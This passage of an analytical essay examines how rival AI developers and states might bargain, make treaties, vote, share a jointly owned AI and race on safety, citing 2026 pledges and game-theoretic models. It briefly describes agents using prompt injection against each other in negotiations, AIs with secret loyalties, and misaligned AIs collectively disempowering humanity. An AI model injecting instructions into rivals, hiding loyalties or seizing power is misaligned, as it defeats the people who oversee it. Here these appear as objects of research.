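Both actors might find it easier to trust an AI that they had built together. They could agree on its training data, watch the training and require both sides' consent for any later change. The AI would need a way to enforce the treaty, such as being able to switch off a violator's chips. In the example, it would have to stay strong enough to make the rising actor hand over 45 even when that actor had an 80% chance of beating the other. Each side would also have to make sure that the other's engineers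 had not given the AI a secret loyalty.

### Hidden systems and races to commit

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre exists far more easily than they can rule out hidden ones. Smuggled chips already make China's computing power hard to estimate, and copies of software are even harder to track. An actor that agrees to delete a dangerous model can do so in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a disk. The copy is harmless until someone runs it, which requires chips, so a treaty that tracks chips limits what hidden models can do. But running a model takes fewer chips than training it.

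The ability to make binding promises also creates a danger, because an actor can bind itself to unreasonable demands. In the first example, each side expects 40 from war. If one side irrevocably commits to fight unless it gets 59, the other does best by accepting 41. Each side therefore wants to commit first. If both do so before learning of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 118 and they fight. Kokotajlo has called this the commitment races problem.

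Suppose both sides must choose simultaneously whether to commit to a demand, and they split the prize evenly if neither does. In the symmetric equilibrium, if the demand is 59, each side commits with 90% probability, so both commit, and therefore fight, 81% of the time. If the demand is 55, each commits with 50% probability and they fight 25% of the time. The larger demand is more dangerous because it leaves the other side so little if it gives way that it has less reason not to commit too. If AI could commit within seconds, people would have little time to notice a rival's commitment before making their own. A rule against committing before talks begin would help, but the parties would have to agree on it before the race to commit started.

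Experiments on bargaining between language models have so far tested simpler situations. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had pairs of models divide shared resources, trade goods and haggle over a price across several turns. Models that misrepresented their private information by pretending to be desperate raised their payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may be harder to fool. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports an international competition in which people wrote instructions for agents, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents tended to do better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used prompt injection, in which one model's message contains text meant to override the other model's instructions.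 Prompt injection is also a risk for program equilibrium, where agents read their rivals' instructions, because those instructions could contain such text.

Neither experiment let one side grow stronger between rounds, so neither gave a side the chance to break a deal after gaining power. Researchers could test the shifting-power example directly by giving two agents the payoffs above and comparing how often the declining agent attacks with and without an enforced promise.

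### Unification by treaty

Bostrom's third route from a multipolar world to a singleton is a treaty among the surviving powers. How those powers enforce the treaty mostly determines whether it keeps many actors or replaces them with one.

If the seven institutions inspect each other and threaten to stop cooperating with any that cheats, they remain seven separate actors with no agency above them. But these threats are weakest against an institution that is about to outgrow the rest. Suppose they instead build an AI to enforce a single rule, such as a cap on training. Each institution still runs its own affairs, but the AI must be able to overpower any of them, or the strongest could ignore it. The AI might then be close to a singleton, though it would lack the control over taxation and territory that Bostrom's definition requires. It could gain that control later if whoever had the right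 to change its instructions gave it more tasks.

The members therefore have to protect their independence through the rules for changing the treaty. If every change needs the consent of all seven, each can refuse to give up more powers, but each can also block a fix the others badly need. If four votes are enough, a majority may end up ruling the other three against their will.

The date of signing also affects how the prize is divided. In the shifting-power example, a binding treaty signed this year gives the declining actor between 40 and 60, while one signed next year gives it between 10 and 30. The rising actor would rather wait, unless it thinks the other will attack in the meantime. Agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows who will be ahead. If each actor thinks it equally likely to be the rising one, both gain from a binding promise to split the prize evenly, because each gets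 the same average share without the risk of war.

### The agreements of 2026

AI developers and governments made several promises about AI in 2026. None comes close to a treaty of this kind, but they are a test of how much checking rivals will accept from each other and what they will bind themselves to do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps in the September essay. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of lasting access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors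 that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Elon Musk of xAI replied only "Dario is right", which does not commit his company to anything.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. METR's arrangement looks more independent. Six of its researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News'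 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block what they publish, except that it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*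 (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a researcher says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

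The wording of the pledges therefore matched, but the access differs a good deal. This is a small example of the commitment problem, because OpenAI could make its promise in September and decide what it meant two months later. Evaluators can also make only part of a slowdown agreement work. They can report that a company has broken its word, but Amodei's plan gives them no power to stop a training run. They might also fail to recognise a dangerous model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the researcher Alex Mallen says it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about behaviour outside the settings tested.

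More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They argue, much as Fearon does, that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want to prepare for later coordination and are not asking anyone to slow down now. The letter does not bind the signatories or their employers.

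On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so a company that wants an easy audit may be able to arrange one.

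The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to see who has failed to act. But a company could meet all of them while developing AI as fast as it can, so the accord does little to stop power from shifting.

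A law could do more, at least among American companies, because the government would enforce the promise that they can't make to each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested in November that Congress require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. This was still a proposal in early December. Such a law would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies.

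### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. When they met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Later in 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

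In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a new dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

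A warning channel is easier to agree on than a limit because using it weakens neither side, but it still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still to come, and that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

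Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds is still involved, and a foreign government could hardly tell how long he thought about it.

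Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent also leads US relations with China, so the Treasury was both negotiating the dialogue and helping to widen the American lead. If the restrictions work, China is the declining actor. Neither government has announced any limit on what the United States may do with its lead.

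## How many actors could decide together

Even if all seven institutions in the imagined liftoff wanted a treaty and trusted each other to keep it, they would still have to choose its terms. Two parties can trade offers until both accept one. Seven can form 120 groups of two or more, any of which might make its own deal, and fifty can form more than a quadrillion. With this many parties, they need a decision rule that sets out who may make proposals, how much support a proposal needs and what happens if none gets it.

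### Unanimity and majority

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every party accepts it. If each party independently accepts with probability 0.95, the chance that all *n* accept is 0.95ⁿ, or about 77% with 5 parties and 8% with 50. The chance that the proposal passes rises quickly if the rule lets a few parties refuse.

| Votes needed | 5 parties | 7 parties | 50 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
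| All | 77% | 70% | 8% |
| All but one | 98% | 96% | 28% |
| Four-fifths | 98% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| More than half | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are for a single vote on a fixed text. A party that refuses can ask for changes, and one change may satisfy several parties that refused for the same reason. But any body that governed AI would have to make many decisions. Five parties that need unanimity on ten separate questions need fifty acceptances, so they are no more likely to pass all ten than fifty parties are to pass one.

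A veto protects each member, but it also lets each hold out for better terms. If a treaty is worth 70 in total to seven members and each demands 15 for its signature, the demands add up to 105 and the treaty fails.

Majority rule removes the veto but lets some members exploit the rest. If seven parties share 70 units equally, each has 10. Any four could vote to take everything and get 17.5 each. The other three could then offer 20 units to one of the four to change sides and split the remaining 50, for almost 17 each. For any division of the 70 units, some majority would gain by changing it.

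An outvoted state can also resist in ways that an outvoted citizen can't. If forty of fifty institutions vote to limit training and the ten that refuse include the leader, the vote passes under a four-fifths rule but may change little. For the limit to hold, the majority must enforce it, or the losers must expect to win enough future votes to make staying worthwhile.

### When only the parties know what they want

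Parties may also reject a good proposal to try to get better terms. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent, where each party alone knows its own gain or loss. They proved that if each party's gain or loss is independent of the others', then under mild conditions the chance of agreeing to a worthwhile proposal approaches zero as the number of parties grows.

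For example, imagine a shared inspection body that costs 12 units per member. Each member is equally likely to gain 10 or 20 from it, and only that member knows which. Those that gain 10 will pay at most 10, so those that gain 20 have to make up the difference. If there are fifty members and 25 of them gain 20, each of the 25 must pay 14. Any one of them can save 4 by claiming to gain only 10. The lie would stop the project only if exactly nine of the other 49 gained 20, and the chance of that is about four in a million. So they all lie, and the fifty members offer 500 units towards a cost of 600. The inspection body is not built, even though it would have been worth 750 to them.

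With two members, each member's claim strongly affects the outcome, and the right payments make honesty worthwhile. The last column of the table shows how often the members would build the inspection body under the best possible scheme, if none could be forced to take part at an expected loss.

| Members | Chance that the body is worth its cost | Chance that the best voluntary scheme builds it |
|---|---|---|
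| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% |
| 7 | 94% | 66% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 19% |

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reached a similar conclusion for parties that know a lot about their neighbours but little about everyone else, provided the procedure ignores who each party is. They found that in a large group, either the outcome stays close to the status quo or the procedure coerces some members. They give American oil fields as a real-world example. Companies that drill into the same field waste less if they run it as one unit, and this was generally agreed. But in 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery of oil, companies had not completely unified as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas.

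Both results concern what happens as a group grows without limit, so they are a much stronger warning for fifty institutions than for five. Rivals who inspect and spy on each other may also know roughly what each would gain. If everyone could see which members gained 20, the group could charge them more.

### Votes and power

Large institutions will probably not accept the same number of votes as small ones. The institutions could weight votes by population, money or computing power, but an actor's share of the votes can be very different from its influence on the result. The Banzhaf index measures that influence by counting the losing groups that each actor could turn into winning ones by joining, then dividing each actor's count by the total for all actors.

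| Votes held by three actors | Votes needed | Shares of power |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 | one-third each |
| 49, 49, 2 | 67 | one-half, one-half, none |
| 51, 47, 2 | 51 | all, none, none |

In the first row, any two actors can pass a proposal, so the one with 2 votes has as much power as the others. If the group requires 67 votes, a proposal passes only when both large actors support it, and the small one's votes never change the result. In the last row, one large actor has gained two votes from the other and can now decide everything alone.

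Something similar happened in the European Economic Community. When it began in 1958, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes in its council, and proposals needed 12 to pass. All the other members had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never decide the outcome of a weighted vote.

Suppose the five American developers voted by simple majority, with votes in proportion to the computing power they used at the end of 2025. Measured by how often each developer's votes would decide the outcome, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each have two-sevenths of the voting power, and Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI would each have one-seventh. SpaceXAI would have as much voting power as Anthropic, even though it has only about half the chips.

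The index counts all groupings as equally likely, though they rarely are. If the two actors with 49 votes each are enemies and always disagree, the actor with 2 votes decides every question, but if they are allies and always agree, it decides none.

Tying voting weights to computing power creates a further danger when one institution is growing faster than the rest. If its share rises from 49% to 51%, it gains full control of the council without breaking any rule. If the treaty instead fixes the weights permanently, the institution's power will eventually far exceed its share of the vote, and it will have more reason to leave.

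### The impossibility theorems

With three or more options, majority voting may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three institutions must choose between freezing AI development, capping it and leaving it unlimited. The first is cautious and prefers a freeze to a cap and a cap to no limits. The second is behind and wants a cap, but prefers no limits to a freeze, which would keep it behind for good. The third is the leader and wants no limits, but prefers a freeze, which would preserve its lead, to a cap, which would let others catch up.

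The first and third institutions prefer a freeze to a cap. The first and second prefer a cap to no limits. The second and third prefer no limits to a freeze. Whichever option the group chooses, two of the three institutions would rather have another. Someone who controls the order of voting can therefore get any of the three options. If the group first chooses between a freeze and a cap and then compares the winner with no limits, no limits wins.

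Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of combining rankings completely avoids such trouble. His theorem covers rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet three conditions at once. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too. The second is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. The third is that no member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

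The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that use rankings to pick a single winner, without chance, when at least three outcomes are possible. Under any such rule, unless one voter always gets its way, a voter can do better in at least one situation by misreporting its preferences. In the example, honest voting leaves the cautious institution with no limits, its worst outcome. If it pretends to prefer a cap to a freeze, the cap wins the first vote and then beats no limits, so the institution gets its second choice.

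Both theorems are compatible with groups making good decisions. When there are only two options, a simple majority meets Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preference. Cycles like the one above may also be rare. If seven parties ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear only about 7.5% of the time.

The theorems also don't apply if the options lie along a line and every party prefers those closer to its ideal. For instance, seven parties with ideal caps of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10 could agree to adopt the middle one, 5. The party that wants 10 would gain nothing by asking for 100, because the middle value would still be 5. The leader in the example above would not meet this condition, because it prefers both extremes to the middle.

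A group can also avoid Arrow's result by taking into account how strongly each party prefers one option to another. But parties then have a reason to exaggerate, and even honest ones may have no common scale for comparing a company's profits with a state's security.

### One AI with several owners

Institutions could build one AI together and agree at the start on what it should pursue, instead of voting on every question. The economist John Harsanyi's work suggests a weighted sum of the parties' welfare as a natural objective for the AI to maximise. The parties would need to agree only once, on the weights.

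In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that policies with fixed weights are generally not Pareto-optimal if the parties have different beliefs. A policy is Pareto-optimal if it cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off, with each party judging by its own initial beliefs.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second arrangement.

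A robot with fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights it always cuts the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30. It gives Alice everything only if her weight is above two-thirds, and Bob everything only if hers is below one-third. Her weight therefore has to depend on what the robot sees. Critch proved that in a Pareto-optimal policy, each party's weight at any moment is proportional to

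(its starting weight) × (the probability it gave to what the AI has since observed).

The AI in effect settles a bet between its owners. If they have the same beliefs, the weights never change and Harsanyi's formula still holds. Critch and Russell (2017) state in *Servant of Many Masters* that the result extends to any number of parties.

Suppose two equally strong states share an AI and start with equal weights. Each year, the first state puts the chance of a major advance in energy technology at 80%, while the second puts it at 40%. Each year with an advance doubles the first state's weight relative to the second's. Each year without one cuts that ratio to a third, because the first state gave that outcome a 20% chance and the second gave it 60%.

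| Years in a row with an advance | First state's weight | Second state's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If the states value shares of each year's new resources as Alice and Bob value cake, the AI gives everything to the first state once its weight passes two-thirds, which happens after two years with advances. Even if advances come in only eight years out of ten, so the first state is wrong in two, its weight is still about 97% at the end.

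Fear of ruin would delay this outcome but not prevent it. If getting nothing is worth −200 to each state instead of 0, the AI takes everything from the second state only when the first state's weight is above 96%. That requires five advances in a row instead of two. The second state may have signed willingly because it put the chance of five in a row at only 1%.

With more owners, the shift takes longer. Suppose fifty institutions start with equal weights, and one of them gives twice as much probability to what happens each year as each of the others does. It has a majority of the weight after six years and 95% after ten. The shared AI then works almost entirely for one member, even though no one has conquered anyone or broken the agreement.

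A leader might have an advantage here because better AI should make better forecasts. If it started with a third of the weight, it could win most of the rest by predicting better than the others. The other members could protect themselves by asking to see its forecasts before they signed. If they came to share its beliefs, nobody's weight would shift. They could also insist on fixed weights and give up what each expects to win from the bet. In the cake example, that means accepting 20 instead of 27.

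In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested the idea in a small computer game. An AI moved around a grid for two owners who each wanted it to reach a different goal. The first owner believed that every move would work, and the second that a fifth of them would go wrong. When every move did work, the AI headed for the second owner's goal at first but turned towards the first owner's after eight successes in a row. In another run, the first move went wrong. The first owner had considered this impossible, so the weight the AI gave to that owner's goal fell to zero at once, and no later evidence could have restored it.

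Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner expected to receive as the game went on. When every move worked, the second owner had good reason for hope until the AI changed direction, when its expectations fell sharply. They warn that parties in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. A state with its own army could do so, which brings back the commitment problem. The theory leaves this out because it assumes the owners choose a policy and then let the AI carry it out. Critch and Russell say researchers still need to model owners who keep some control.

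Pareto optimality is also a weak standard. As Critch points out, a policy can meet it by serving one party and ignoring the other, though no state would sign such a deal. The parties still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement.

### AI as a mediator

AI could also help the parties reach agreement. The best-known evidence comes from Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and trained it to maximise a group's approval of the statements it writes. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts all of them will endorse. The members then criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

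The study had 5,734 participants. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but sharing opinions alone did not have this effect. The system also featured dissenting views prominently instead of simply siding with the majority.

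This is good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different views will accept. If it could do the same for institutions, large groups would benefit most. If each party's chance of accepting a proposal rises from 95% to 99%, the chance that all of them accept rises from 77% to 95% with five parties, but from 8% to about 61% with fifty.

However, the participants had little to lose by changing their minds and no obvious reason to lie about their views, and endorsing a statement didn't commit them to give anything up. A minister who endorses a limit on her country's AI may put its security at risk, and she has to persuade a government that took no part in the discussion. A system that seeks approval might also produce vague wording that rivals interpret differently, such as a promise of human involvement in military decisions.

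Rivals would also have to agree on a mediator. Google DeepMind helped to build the Habermas Machine, and its competitors might suspect that a mediator owned by DeepMind would favour Google or pass on what they said in confidence. The rivals could build a mediator together, or each could use its own AI to check every draft.

There has been little other testing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that despite much speculation, relatively few experiments have measured how well language models help people deliberate. The large negotiation competition between AI agents came later, but it is closer to commercial bargaining and left out shifts in power.

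Ammann (2026), in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, is more hopeful. She argues that many deals that would benefit everyone fail because it takes too much effort to find out the facts, work out what one wants, negotiate and check that others keep their word. AI representatives could negotiate many deals in parallel and think each one through far more thoroughly than any human negotiator could. But making negotiation easier doesn't remove the incentive to lie that Mailath and Postlewaite identified. In the inspection example, a loyal AI representative would also claim that its client gained only 10. Ammann recognises this problem and wants negotiation procedures that parties can't manipulate. In large groups, though, no such procedure can always produce the best outcome if participation must also be voluntary.

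### People outside the agreement

Even a unanimous agreement can do more harm than good. Suppose seven institutions accept a deal in which each of them gains 10 units and each of 43 outsiders loses 5. The members gain 70 in total, and the outsiders lose 215. The members might agree to divide the resources of space among themselves, to keep the price of AI high, or to skip safety tests that mainly benefit the public. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that harm to others from competition between institutions with AI is the most likely source of existential risk, but institutions that cooperate can also harm others.

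People whose institutions are members may have little say either. If seven states with equal populations decide by majority, and each government represents just over half of its people, four governments representing about 29% of the total population can carry a vote. A company's vote may represent only its shareholders or its founder. Citizens of a country without a seat have no vote, even if the council's decisions determine what work they can find.

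The group could give outsiders seats, but under unanimity every new member makes agreement less likely. If each member has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, adding twenty representatives to the seven institutions would lower the chance that it passes from 70% to 25%. A majority rule would avoid this, but the institutions that own the chips might then refuse to be bound by people who own none. The treaty could also include protections for outsiders and let any member, or an independent court, block a decision that violates them.

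The owners of a shared AI could give the welfare of outsiders a weight in its objective. This weight would have to be fixed, because people without advanced AI would probably make worse forecasts than the institutions, and they would lose their share if the weight depended on forecast accuracy.

Ammann acknowledges that efficient bargaining doesn't guarantee fairness, since those who start with more tend to gain more. She suggests that this might be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 units and Bob with 1, and both amounts double every year, Bob is always one year behind Alice. That may be a good answer for medicine or housing, where Bob cares mostly about what he has, but it is a poor one for military power, because Alice would always be twice as strong.

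## Dangers while the competition lasts

In the imagined liftoff, everyone else has to live with the rivalry among the seven institutions until they unite by agreement or one of them wins. Early dominance would end the rivalry, but the future would then depend on one winner and the AI it had built. Whether early dominance or continued rivalry is safer depends on how likely each AI is to go wrong, how many have to go right, and whether competition makes developers careless.

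### One gamble or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several AIs to one because a larger group is more likely to include some that are aligned, meaning they share human values. These AIs could advocate for people even as a minority. Small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and people with some AI allies might do the same.

Their argument depends on how many allies people would need. The table uses their assumption that each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and treats those chances as independent.

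| People are safe if | 1 AI | 5 AIs | 50 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI is aligned | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| At least a twentieth are | 10% | 41% | 89% |
| At least a fifth are | 10% | 41% | 2% |
| More than half are | 10% | 0.9% | almost 0% |
| All are | 10% | 0.001% | almost 0% |

A large group of AIs is good for people if people need less than a tenth of the group on their side, and bad if they need more. If one misaligned AI could kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered disease, all of the AIs would have to be aligned. Having more AIs would then be worse, even with much better alignment methods. If each AI had a 90% chance of being aligned, people would have a 90% chance of safety with one AI, 59% with five and 0.5% with fifty.

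Having many AIs raises the chance that at least one is aligned, but shared mistakes would remove much of that benefit. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a flaw in everyone's training methods misaligns every AI, and that otherwise each independently has a 50% chance of being aligned. Each AI then has a 10% chance of being aligned, but the chance that at least one is aligned is only 19% with five AIs and 20% with fifty. Rivals keep up with each other partly by copying methods and training on each other's outputs, which helps preserve the balance but also makes their AIs more likely to fail together.

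War is the objection that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take most seriously. People could become a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AIs, even if many of the AIs were on their side. The table gives an 89% chance of safety with fifty AIs. If there were also a 1% chance each year of a war that wipes out humanity, the chance of safety would fall to 10% after about 217 years, the same as with the single gamble. If the yearly chance were 5%, this would take about 43 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't estimate the risk of war themselves.

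AIs could also push people aside without any one AI ruling the others. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether misaligned AIs will collectively disempower humanity, which they could do without a shared plan. European empires fought each other for centuries but still took most of Africa and the Americas between them. Peace among the AIs might be no better for people, because the AIs could settle their disputes by dividing up what people own.

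### The safety race

Competition may also make each AI more dangerous. In the best-known model of this, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

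A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

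*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. Below that limit, twice as many teams means half as much safety. A team that rarely expects to win loses little by making its own AI dangerous.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just over *Δ* lower, and would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *Δ*. If it holds back, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It holds back as long as *s* is no greater than *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, and it falls to zero when the leader has no lead.

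Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | They know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 7 | 43% | 50% | 55% |
| 50 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

More teams and more knowledge both make disaster more likely here, while less enmity reduces the risk. If *e* falls to 0.5 and no team knows anything, the risk disappears for five or seven teams but is still 84% for fifty.

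More teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger teams take fewer risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With *µ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. But with fifty teams it is 77%, because even the strongest team then has so many rivals that it skimps on safety.

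A small gap between rivals makes it harder for the leader to dominate, but under the formula *Δ*/*e* it also leaves the leader less room for precautions, so closely matched rivals may not keep each other safe. In this model, merging teams would usually lower the risk of disaster but leave fewer independent actors.

The percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows what *µ* or *e* would be for a real race. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Some precautions do, but customers and generals want AI that does what they ask, so some safety work may help a developer compete.

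In later models, the race unfolds over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each of many rounds. Unsafe development is faster, but a team that chooses it may suffer a setback and lose all its progress. The more often it skips precautions, the greater its risk. Because the setback hurts only that team, it has more reason to be careful than in a race where its disaster would also ruin its rivals.

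*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two newer results. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to approach a safety threshold, beyond which they share a risk of disaster. The firms may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Keeping to a slower pace is harder when their capabilities are hidden.

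This last result complicates the finding that ignorance is safer. A team that makes a single choice may be more careful if it doesn't know how close its rivals are, but teams that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are slowing down too. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

Competition could weaken precautions in several ways. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that hurried teams find it harder to set up the security that would prevent an accidental or unauthorised release. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses Carlsmith's model, which compares what AI can do with what developers can handle safely. Some safety work only measures these two levels, and is useful only if a developer will stop when AI's capabilities are about to exceed what it can handle safely. A developer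 that refuses to stop wastes much of that work. It also has reason to assign most of its people and AI systems to improving capabilities and fending off rivals.

Governments may not curb the dangers of competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risk and for rivals to work together on safety.

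### People in simulated races

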